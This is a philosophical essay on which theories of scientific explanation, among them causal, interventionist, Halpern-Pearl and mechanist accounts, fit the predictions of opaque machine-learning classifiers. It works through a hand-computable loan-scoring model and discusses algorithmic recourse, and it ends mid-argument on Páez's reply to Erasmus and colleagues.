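# Which kinds of explanation fit the predictions of opaque machine-learning systems

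## The question and the concepts it needs

Machine-learning systems sort cases into classes or give them scores. A bank's system may mark a loan application "approve" or "decline", and a hospital's may mark a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". The output for a single case is a *prediction*, and what the bank or doctor does with it is a *decision*. Many such systems are *opaque*, meaning that people cannot follow the route from input to output well enough to say why the system made a particular prediction. People affected by these predictions still ask why, and computer scientists have developed many techniques for answering them, usually called explainable AI. Whether the answers are good depends partly on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have disagreed about since the middle of the twentieth century.

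### How training produces a classifier

Developers usually make classifiers by supervised learning. The developer collects past cases, each with an input, such as the details of an old loan, and a label that gives the right answer, such as whether the borrower paid it back. The developer also picks a family of mathematical functions, for instance all neural networks of a certain size and layout. These networks differ only in their *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside them. A *loss function* measures how far a network's output is from the label, and training searches for weights that make the average loss on the past cases small.

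Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The computer starts from random weights and then repeats one small correction many times over. For each weight w it computes

new w = old w − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the step lowers that weight. Afterwards the developer tries the network on a test set, which contains only cases that played no part in training. If it does well there, it usually goes into use. From then on a new case enters, the computer runs the arithmetic, and a label or a score comes out.

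In a neural network, that arithmetic runs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. The developer chooses the layout and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the weights.

### Why a network is opaque when every weight is on the table

A developer can print out all the weights of a trained network, but Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put their number at millions in a typical model and trillions in the largest. Size is only part of the problem. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, and attributes its opacity to the lack of an interpretation. In an ordinary linear regression, each coefficient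 belongs to a meaningful variable, such as income or age, and shows how much that variable adds. A weight deep inside a network links one unit to another, and in general no one can translate it into a statement about borrowers or tumours. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that many networks develop internal patterns that track abstract properties of their inputs. These patterns do not line up with individual weights, so a person who knew every weight might still lack the relevant knowledge.

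Most of this literature starts from a definition of opacity that predates deep learning and comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of it at t. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. The same network can be opaque to a loan officer but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to someone after a better tool for inspecting it becomes available. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses, Humphreys later also applied the label "representational opacity" to deep networks, meaning that what a network represents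 about the world is only implicit in it and people often do not know how to extract it.

Under a strict reading of the 2009 definition, one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys left open which elements count as "relevant". Zednik counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain some other element or the final output. So before anyone can tell whether a system is opaque to a loan applicant, they have to settle what sort of fact would explain its output. Zednik lists several candidates for a single computer (the magnetisation of its registers, the strings of binary digits, even a goal that such a string stands for) and holds that all of them are equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everybody. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether they are equally legitimate.

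### The loan example

A model small enough to work by hand makes the rival accounts easier to compare. Imagine a bank that scores each applicant on three features: yearly income in thousands, number of missed payments, and years at the current address. The score is

z = 0.1·income − 2·max(0, missed payments − 1) + 0.2·years at address − 4

and the output is "approve" if z ≥ 0 and "decline" otherwise. Ten thousand of extra income is worth one point. The first missed payment costs nothing, and each one after it costs two points. Five years at an address earn one point, and everybody starts four points down.

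The applicant whose case matters most has an income of 40, three missed payments and two years at the address. Income contributes 4 points, the missed payments take away 2 × 2 = 4, the address adds 0.4, and the fixed term takes away another 4. That gives z = −3.6, and the output is "decline". Two other people, A and C, get through:

| Person | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Years at address | z | Output |
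|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 3 | 2 | −3.6 | decline |
| A | 60 | 0 | 5 | 3 | approve |
| C | 80 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | approve |

A differs from the applicant on every feature, C on income alone.

This model is deliberately readable, so that anyone can check how each account of explanation applies to it. It resembles a traditional credit scorecard, which, as *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes, lets a lender see what counted against an applicant by comparing the points for each feature with the average. More complex credit models need added techniques to produce such a list, and for some of those techniques the result depends on the order in which the features are considered. An account that gives a wrong or empty answer about the loan model, where all the facts are available, is unlikely to work for a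 deep network. Even an account that does well here may still be useless in practice, because the hard part with real systems is obtaining the facts.

### Three things one may want explained

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) adopts a working definition that many philosophers share, on which an explanation is an answer to a *why-question*, such as "why is it the case that X?". X is the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, and whatever explains it is the *explanans*. If a window shatters because somebody threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is the explanans. People who ask "why?" about a classifier may have at least three explananda in mind, and an explanation of one is easy to mistake for an explanation of another.

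They may want to know why the model gave this output. For the declined applicant, the formula and the three inputs contain all the relevant information.

Or they may want to know why the model came to be as it is. Why does the second missed payment take off two points and not one? If the bank fitted its numbers to old loans, the answer lies in the records of past borrowers, the loss function, and someone's choice of a formula that excuses the first missed payment. For neural networks, philosophers differ on how hard this question is. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training procedure as transparent, and points out that students in a first course often have to program it. Stein and Raidl find opacity in training too, and call it *learning opacity*. Someone with the code, the data and the settings has a complete description of how the weights will move,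 but can rarely foresee even the rough outcome. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which two ways of drawing the random starting weights, both from uniform distributions, produced test errors that differed by as much as 12%. The two positions are compatible, because a simple training rule can have complex consequences.

The remaining explanandum is why the world is as the model predicts. In the loan example, this means explaining why people with records like the applicant's fall behind on their loans. A lost job could cause both the earlier missed payments and the later ones, but the formula has no variable for jobs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) distinguishes two levels of explanation using the example of Alice, a patient who gets an unexpected diagnosis from an algorithm. A *model-level* explanation covers why the algorithm produced that diagnosis, whether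 or not it is true, while a *system-level* explanation concerns the biology. Model-level explanations are generally easier to compute, because an analyst can change one input at a time and watch the output, whereas system-level explanations need assumptions about how the real variables depend on each other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the best technique depends on the target of the explanation. They compared two versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its input features. The *interventional* version sets features to chosen values and ignores how they are related in the data. The *observational* version uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones. The researchers trained a model to predict default on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, ranked the features for each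 applicant, and then replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

The loan test slightly favors the winning version, since it measures success by the model's own output. But the results also differ because the observational version can credit a feature that the model never uses. In another trial, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, and it still received credit because it correlates with features the model did use. Such credit is useful to a researcher looking for genes to test, but it is an error for an applicant who wants to know what the bank's formula did.

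Real credit data can mislead in the opposite direction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares a plain linear model of credit risk with an *ensemble*, a model that pools several others. The interest rate and the record of past default were among the features with the most weight in the linear model, but ranked twelfth and sixteenth out of seventeen in the ensemble. The borrowers' past still mattered, because the lender's own loan grade, which ranked second in the ensemble, already depended on both features. A refusal letter that left out the default record could therefore be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

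Choosing what to explain (the explanandum) leaves open what should explain it (the explanans). Räz makes this point against the common claim that people affected by a prediction have no interest in the model's internal workings. They may want only the output explained, but the best explanation of it may still draw on the model's internal structure or training.

### Explaining and justifying

In ordinary speech, explaining a decision often means defending it. Theories of scientific explanation set that use aside and address why things happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes clear. In the loan example, the sum that ends in −3.6 explains the output, but it doesn't settle whether two points for a missed payment is fair, or whether the bank should count years at an address at all. A loan officer might defend the refusal by pointing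 to the applicant's other debts. That could be a good justification, but it wouldn't explain the output, because the formula ignores those debts.

The law tends to conflate explanation and justification. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that the right to an explanation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation arguably aims at justification, because people who face a decision want the reasons that support it. They add that nobody can state those reasons without explaining, at least in part, how the decision came about.

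Whether opacity does harm also depends on whether the justification for a finding or decision rests on the model's output. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots, the signature, from their geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and they used it to identify the few geometric quantities worth studying. The justification of what they then found did not rest on the network, so its opacity did them no harm. A declined applicant is in a different position because the decision rests on the model's output.

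### From Hempel's model to five rival views

Modern debate begins with Carl Hempel, who with Paul Oppenheim published the *deductive-nomological* model in 1948. On this model, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires, and the explanandum is its conclusion. To understand an event is to see that, given the laws and the circumstances, one should have expected it. The loan example nearly fits, since "decline" follows from the formula and the values 40, 3 and 2. The formula is not a law of nature, because the bank could change it, but it holds for every application the bank runs through it.

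Counterexamples weakened support for the model. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. One can also deduce the height from the length of the shadow, yet the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, anyone who knows that z = −3.6, that income is 40 and that the applicant has two years at the address can deduce three missed payments, but the score does not explain why the applicant missed them. In a counterexample from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The outcome can be deduced from his taking the pills, even though they are irrelevant to it. Salmon tried to solve these problems first with statistical relevance and later with physical causal processes. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher based explanation on a theory's power to unify many facts. Bas van Fraassen made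 explanation depend on context, including what the questioner wants to know and which alternatives they have in mind. On such views, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) notes, no explanation is ideal in every context. No theory of explanation has won general agreement. Accounts of causal explanation have multiplied since about 1990, enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers them in a separate entry, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), and leaves non-causal accounts to another.

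Five views matter most for machine learning. On the causal view, explaining a prediction means citing factors that would have changed it had someone set them differently. Mechanists explain it by describing the parts inside the model, what each part does and how they work together. A third, more varied group appeals to mathematical facts, or to what the designers built the system to do, and denies that an explanation must cite causes. Contrastive accounts answer the question "why P rather than Q?", where P (the *fact*) happened and Q (the *foil*) did not, so the right answer can change with the foil. Finally, some philosophers would explain a prediction much as we explain a person's action, by something like beliefs, goals and reasons. They draw on everyday psychological vocabulary and on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational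 agent. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that this everyday vocabulary often makes it possible for the person affected to understand an explanation at all.

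## Explaining a prediction by its causes

On the causal view, a good answer to "why was I declined?" names something that would have changed the output had it been different. Part of the case for this view is psychological. Miller (2017) thought that researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys findings from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, drawing on more than 250 publications. It concentrates on everyday explanation, in which one person tells another why a particular event happened, and gives less space to how scientists explain general relationships. Miller holds that accounts of explanation in both philosophy and psychology stress that explanations refer to causes.

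Miller also reports that explanations work better on people when they cite causes than when they cite probabilities. If the bank told the applicant that most people with three missed payments get the same answer, the applicant would still want to know why. As Miller reads the evidence, a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless its cause is explained too. Other experiments suggest that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. Gerstenberg and colleagues, whose work Miller describes, tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide, after which one ball went through a gate or missed it. The viewers' gaze followed the path that the ball would have taken without the collision.

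This evidence is about which explanations people look for and accept. Miller points out that a system meant to win trust might do better to give a convincing explanation than the most likely one, so we can't judge whether an explanation is correct by whether it satisfies people.

Miller sets aside some non-causal explanations, such as explanations of "what happened" and of "what was meant by a particular remark". A declined applicant asks for neither. Miller calls these cases out of scope and says they pose different challenges for explainable AI, but does not call them illegitimate. The passage is therefore narrower than the dismissal of all non-causal explanation that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh attributes to the survey. The survey also includes Aristotle's "formal cause", by which a pen contains ink because it is a pen and pens contain ink.

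### Woodward's account of causes

The philosopher James Woodward starts from a commonsense idea: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. Most of the work goes into saying what the right way is. When air pressure drops, the barometer falls and a storm follows, so the barometer predicts the storm, yet pushing its needle down doesn't bring one on. An experimenter who pushed the needle down only on low-pressure days would get the wrong answer. A proper test needs an *intervention*, which sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves everything that does not depend on it unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a process I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

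1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
4. I leaves Y's other causes at their old values, except those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

In the loan example, changing the missed-payments field from 3 to 1, and nothing else, meets all four conditions. If the engineer's keystroke also raised the income field, the change would violate the second condition. If a manager who was also overriding scores by hand ordered the change, it would violate the third.

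Woodward's account of explanation builds on this. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation, explaining why E took the value e requires a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which together must entail that E = e. The generalisation must also show how E would have differed had C been different. The bank's formula and the values 40, 3 and 2 meet these requirements for the declined applicant, since anyone can put other values into the formula and calculate the result.

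Hempel's model already included the generalisation, the actual values and the deduction. The extra requirement rules out the counterexamples. The man on birth control pills would not get pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. The score doesn't explain the missed payments either, because an engineer who overwrote −3.6 with 5 would change the output to "approve" but not the payment record.

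Woodward also drops Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law of nature. Hooke's law, on which a spring's pull is proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the pull within its range. The bank's formula isn't a law of nature either, but it can explain in the same way.

The loan example would be hard to fit into causal-process theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Woodward's account. On these theories, a cause must pass energy or some similar quantity to its effect along a continuous path. A missed payment is something that didn't happen, so it has nothing to pass on and can't cause a refusal in this sense. Interventionists can count omissions as causes. They can say that a plant died because the gardener failed to water it, since watering would have kept it alive.

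Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that if an explanation improves by answering more what-if questions, the most detailed explanation is always the best. For an opaque network, that would be a list of every weight, which determines the output for any input, but nobody can follow it. An interventionist can reply that the list explains the output even though it gives nobody understanding, but then a person can have a complete causal explanation and still lack the understanding they asked for.

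### Halpern and Pearl on single events

Woodward's basic definition covers general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out to define the cause of a single event, or *actual cause*. They describe a situation with a *structural causal model*, a set of variables and equations in which each equation specifies how one variable depends on others. Some variables get their values from outside the model. In the loan example, these would be whatever determined the entries on the application form. The equations then fix the three inputs, the score and the output. To represent an intervention, they replace a variable's equation with a chosen value.

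Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of the definition. All have the same skeleton. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** X has some other possible value x′ such that, had X been x′, the outcome would not have happened, perhaps with certain other variables held at fixed values.
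- **AC3:** X = x contains nothing superfluous. If a smaller part of it already meets the first two conditions, the rest is no part of the cause.

Without the "perhaps", AC2 is the *but-for* test that lawyers use, under which faulty brakes caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without them. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

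The original 2001 definition fixes this by letting us suppose that Billy did not throw. But supposing instead that Suzy did not throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, so Halpern and Pearl added a clause to exclude it. They tightened the clause in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw counts as a cause.

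The declined applicant's case needs none of this machinery, because three changes each flip the output alone:

| Change | New input (income, missed payments, years) | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments cut to 1 | (40, 1, 2) | 0.4 | approve |
| Income raised to 76 | (76, 3, 2) | 0 | approve |
| Years at address raised to 20 | (40, 3, 20) | 0 | approve |

Halpern proves that anything that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so all three inputs are causes of the refusal.

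The versions give different results for poorer applicants. Take someone with an income of 10, three missed payments and no years at the address, for whom z = 1 − 4 + 0 − 4 = −7. Removing the missed payments would raise the score only to −3, so they fail the but-for test. They still count as a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, which let us suppose an income of 60. At that income the missed payments decide the output, because z is −2 with three of them and 2 with one. The 2015 definition keeps income at 10, so the missed payments are not a cause on their own. They can't be part of a joint cause either, because a high enough income or enough years at the address would flip the output alone, and AC3 then excludes the other factors.

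That is an odd result, because the missed payments account for four of the seven points, and a refusal letter to this person should surely mention them. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* mentions a notion from Pearl's earlier work that fits better, the *contributory cause*, which is roughly one that makes a difference only in combination with a change to something else. Halpern grants that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

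### Selecting among the causes

The refusal has three causes, and neither Woodward's account nor Halpern and Pearl's gives a reason to put one of them first. They can't be ranked by the size of the change either, because the changes are two payments, 36 thousand a year and 18 years of residence, which have no common unit. The bank could instead print the whole formula, so that the applicant could work out the answer to any what-if question. That would be reasonable with three inputs, but with several hundred it would help the applicant little more than a printout of weights.

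Michael Strevens's *kairetic* account, another causal theory covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a procedure for trimming explanations. It starts with premises that entail the event and mirror its causes. It then removes every premise the entailment doesn't need and weakens the others as far as the entailment allows, which removes unnecessary precision. Given an income of 40 and two years at the address, "three missed payments" weakens to "at least two", and "two years" can then weaken to "under ten". But one could instead keep the three missed payments and weaken the income to "under 76". Neither result is weaker overall than the other, and both still mention all three inputs.

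Miller finds that people pick one or two causes out of many, partly by comparing what happened with what they had expected. Contrastive accounts of explanation build on this habit.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Changing one input may flip the model's output, but the applicant may not get the same result by making that change in real life, because other inputs may change with it. Suppose the only job that pays 76 is in another city. The applicant takes it, moves house and applies again with an income of 76, three missed payments and no years at the address. The score is 7.6 − 4 + 0 − 4 = −0.4, and the output is still "decline".

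An intervention that raised income to 76 and left the other two fields unchanged would still have produced "approve". But taking the job also changed the applicant's address, which affected the output by a second route, so taking the job fails the second condition on interventions. After a move, the applicant would need to earn 80 to be approved.

Computer scientists call the means of obtaining a better outcome *algorithmic recourse*. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice of this kind has to treat an action as an intervention in the world and account for all its effects on other features. They show that an action read directly from the nearest input with a better output may be impossible, or may take more effort than necessary. The loan example illustrates the second problem. Reaching 20 years at the address would take 18 more years. But suppose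 the applicant, by staying put, also keeps a job in which income rises by 3 thousand a year. After eight years, income is 64 and years at the address are 10, which gives z = 6.4 − 4 + 2 − 4 = 0.4. Advice that ignores the link between address and income would overstate the wait by ten years.

Banks rarely know these causal links. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that no one can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. They offered two methods for giving advice that will probably work. One averages over many candidate equations and assumes that the unexplained variation follows a bell curve. The other makes no assumption about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. In their tests, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that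 ignored the uncertainty. The proof limits advice about what to do next, but the formula is still enough to explain the original refusal.

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, thinks that most techniques in the field blur the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the part of the world it describes. Everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few say whether they should be faithful to the model or to the world, a problem Watson calls "ambiguous fidelity". Watson accepts Woodward's account and holds that all of these techniques are meant to answer a causal question, namely why the model predicted this outcome rather than another for this input. A successful answer must be accurate, cite factors sufficient for the outcome, and show that changing those factors would have changed the outcome.

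Watson also explains why it is easier to find the causes of a model's prediction than causes in the world. Someone looking for causes in the world has to assume that the future will resemble the past, worry about hidden common causes, and accept that the same patient can never be seen both treated and untreated. These problems don't arise with a fixed, deterministic model that can be queried. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. If lowering the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis, then heart rate caused the prediction. But in Jack's body, heart rate may be only a sign of an unmeasured process that causes the disease, and the altered record may describe a patient who could not exist.

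Watson uses the distinction to settle a dispute over methods that shuffle a feature's values among cases and ignore how features are related. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch complained that shuffling pregnancy status in medical data forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men. If it does badly on them, pregnancy will look important even where it is unrelated to the outcome. Watson replies that such methods are unsuited to finding causes in the world but still suit an audit of the model, for example to find out whether it relies on race. Chen and colleagues' results fit this view. In the most famous case where explaining the model differs from explaining the world, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. That case matters mostly for decisions about treatment.

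None of this counts against the causal view. It does mean that anyone who cites a cause has to say whether it is a cause in the model or in the world. (The philosopher Stefan Buijsman denies that models have causes in the first place, an objection that belongs with mathematical explanation.)

### Learning the causes of a black box's behaviour

Changing inputs one at a time works well when each input means something. But an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and few people would find it useful to learn that a certain pixel caused a diagnosis. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) look for causes among features that people can recognise, such as "has a curved beak". They record these features for each image, add the model's prediction, and run FCI, an existing algorithm that learns causal structure from data.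 FCI tests which variables stay correlated after accounting for others, and uses the results to narrow down the causal graphs that could have produced the pattern. The only background knowledge the researchers supply is that a prediction cannot cause a feature of the image.

In the causal graph, a plain arrow from a feature to the prediction means that the feature is a cause of the prediction. A double-headed arrow means that the two are correlated only because they share a cause that is not among the listed features. A third kind of edge leaves both possibilities open. Sani and colleagues note that no hidden factor can confound the pixels and the prediction, because the pixels fully determine the prediction. Confounding arises when one describes the image in a few human terms and leaves something out.

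The researchers first tried the method on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The labelling rule made a positive label more likely if an image contained a vertical bar or a circle, and other shapes had no effect. Rectangles tended to appear with circles, so they correlated with the label. A network trained on the pixels reached 81% accuracy on 2,000 held-out images. The researchers then deliberately left circles off the list of features. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and joined rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow, which correctly indicated that something was missing. Because the network was fairly accurate, the researchers hoped that its output had the same causes as the labels, but they did not check this by adding and removing rectangles.

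Two experiments with real images followed. For birds, the researchers sorted photographs into nine groups, trained a network that classified 87% of test images correctly, and ran the causal analysis with 26 features on 50 resampled versions of the data. The analysis most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. For chest X-rays, they used 120 images with pneumonia and 119 without, seven findings from radiologists' reports, and 100 resamplings. The network was correct about 75% of the time. Effusion (a build-up of fluid), infiltration and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) stood out among the seven findings.

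The X-ray result is weaker than it looks, although Sani and colleagues call it reassuring because doctors associate these conditions with pneumonia. The comparison images had reports that listed no findings, so none of the seven findings could occur among them. Any network that could tell the two groups apart, by whatever means, would have produced output that correlated with the more common findings.

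Their comparison with two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, is more persuasive. Both tools score parts of an input by how much they contribute to the output, and on these images both highlighted regions. A highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape or its pattern mattered, and a highlighted patch of lung could contain several conditions. The causal graphs separate such features. However, the graphs describe the network's behaviour across all the images, while LIME and SHAP address one image at a time. A patient who asks about a single scan would learn from a graph what generally influences the network, but not what influenced its prediction for that scan.

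For single cases, a direct experiment is better. Sani and colleagues describe one involving Google's image-labelling service, which had labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". When users crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The users had intervened on a feature anyone can understand, and they needed no access to the model's insides. Google apologised and revised the system, but denied any evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone.

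### Karimi's claim that all explainable AI is causal

Woodward's account leaves room for explanations that cite no causes. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), whose full title calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", leaves much less. Karimi observes that the field has produced so many conflicting methods that researchers now write surveys of its surveys. Many blame the lack of any standard for a correct explanation. Karimi argues that the system's true structural causal model is such a standard, though it is hard to reach.

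Karimi divides requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work), and two about a decision (why this output, and why another output for another input). Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" when it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. Two theorems then state that full access to the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to all six questions. It is necessary in that any causal model that differs from the true one gets at least one of the six wrong.

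The first theorem adds little to the definition of a complete answer as whatever the true model predicts. Under this definition, anyone who has the true model has the complete answers. The theorem otherwise relies only on the standard fact that a structural causal model determines the results of every observation, intervention and what-if question about its variables.

The second theorem assumes that, for any two different causal models under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers. This is nearly the theorem's conclusion, because it means that a model that differs from the true one must be wrong on at least one question. Without the assumption, the theorem would fail. For example, suppose a causal model has a hidden variable for luck. Replacing it with a variable for bad luck, and reversing its sign wherever it appears, changes the equations but leaves every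 prediction about the observed variables the same, including every what-if prediction.

Even with the assumption, "wrong about at least one of six" does not show that each question needs a causal model. Karimi notes in the appendix that certain causal models with differently directed arrows produce the same data, and that neither of the questions about data can distinguish them. If so, one could answer both data questions correctly with the wrong causal model.

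Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and answers that the definition sets a target. Statisticians similarly define the best possible classifier, which they can almost never build, and measure real ones against it. The comparison is useful, but it favours the critic, because people agree that a classifier should make few errors before anyone defines the best one, whereas they have no prior agreement that a good explanation is one that matches a causal model. A philosopher who thinks that mathematical facts can explain a prediction would reject the definition, and the theorems give them no reason to reconsider.

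The paper also conflates the predictive model with the world it predicts. Its definition and both theorems refer to one true causal model, which the theorems describe as the source of the data, although a footnote distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world, and a later passage assigns questions about data to the world's causal model and questions about internal architecture to the model's own. This affects the proof that one needs causal knowledge to say how a model turns inputs into outputs. Karimi warns there that a hidden variable might affect both input and output, or that the output might cause the input. Either could happen if "output" means whether borrowers default, but neither can if it means the score the bank's formula returns, as Watson points out for models of this kind, and as do Sani and colleagues. Anyone who can run the formula can see how three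 missed payments change the score, whether or not a lost job caused them.

One could repair the argument by joining the two into one large causal model, in which events in the applicant's life determine the entries on the form and the formula turns those entries into an output. The moving-house case needs such a model, and Karimi's position is most convincing for recourse. Most other questions need only part of the model. Karimi partly concedes this, writing that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what a person wants to do.

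Finding the causal model of the world is often impossible in practice, because hidden common causes lead the algorithms to wrong results and the data may fit several causal graphs equally well. By contrast, the developers of a neural network already have every equation in its causal model. Karimi describes research into the internal workings of networks as exact causal discovery, but adds that people cannot follow billions of low-level parts. To be useful, the equations have to be grouped into fewer variables that a person can understand and that still behave as the network does.

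## Explaining a prediction by the model's internal mechanism

Changing a model's inputs one at a time shows which of them affect the output, but not how the model produces that output. Mechanists think a good explanation has to cover both.

### From causal processes to organised parts

In the 1980s, Wesley Salmon argued that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. That structure consists of *causal processes* and the *causal interactions* between them. A causal process carries its own structure, or a mark left on it, continuously through space and time. A rolling ball is a causal process, because a scratch on it stays there as it rolls. A moving shadow isn't one, because a bump in the wall distorts it only while it crosses the bump. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when a sound wave meets its inverse in noise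 cancellation and the two cancel out.

With Salmon's account, we can trace the physical connections behind an event, but we have trouble telling which of them matter. For example, a cue ball carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk into a collision, and only the momentum explains where the other ball goes.

The *new mechanists* start from the phenomenon and include only what contributes to it. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about mechanisms* (2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. In a cell's mechanism for making proteins, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and one activity is the RNA binding to the ribosome. Many philosophers now use a looser definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) attributes to Stuart Glennan and others. On this definition, a mechanism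 may work only once, and it consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon.

Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from an *aggregate*, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of its parts. In the loan model, income and years at the address add points as in an aggregate, but the rule for missed payments depends on the order of its steps. It subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with 0, and then doubles the result. If it replaced negative numbers before subtracting 1, people with no missed payments would gain two points, and A's score would rise from 3 to 5.

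### Whether the standard accounts already cover neural networks

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks need no new theory of explanation, because four existing theories apply to them as they would to any scientific phenomenon. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. In the test, it agreed with experts on 77% of images when choosing among four categories, and on 87% when choosing between "dense" and "non-dense". In a hospital trial, the figures were 90% and 94%.

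The four accounts are Hempel's deductive-nomological model, his *inductive-statistical* model, Salmon's causal-mechanical account and the new mechanist account. In the inductive-statistical model, a statistical law makes the explanandum probable without entailing it. The table shows how Erasmus and colleagues apply each account to the mammogram network and gives a counterpart from the loan example.

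| Account | Mammogram network | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | The weights, the layout, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins together entail the label | The formula and the values 40, 3 and 2 entail "decline" |
| Inductive-statistical | The training procedure and data make it probable that the labels are accurate | The fit to past loans makes it probable that the outputs are accurate |
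| Causal-mechanical | The layers' operations are processes, and the signals between nodes are interactions | Three entries pass through the formula and meet in a sum |
| New mechanist | Nodes and layers are the entities, and signalling is the activity | One part counts missed payments after the first, another adds up the points, and a third compares the total with zero |

Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, a claim they call the *indefeasibility thesis*. A deduction is still a deduction however many premises it has, and the same is true of a mechanism and its parts. Complexity can make an explanation hard to understand, but they treat understanding as a separate matter.

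Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is trivial if it means only that something, known or unknown, produced the prediction, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced it. Erasmus and colleagues had already set the trivial reading aside as irrelevant to explainable AI, so the dispute is about whether such a description can always be given. Páez objects to each of the four accounts.

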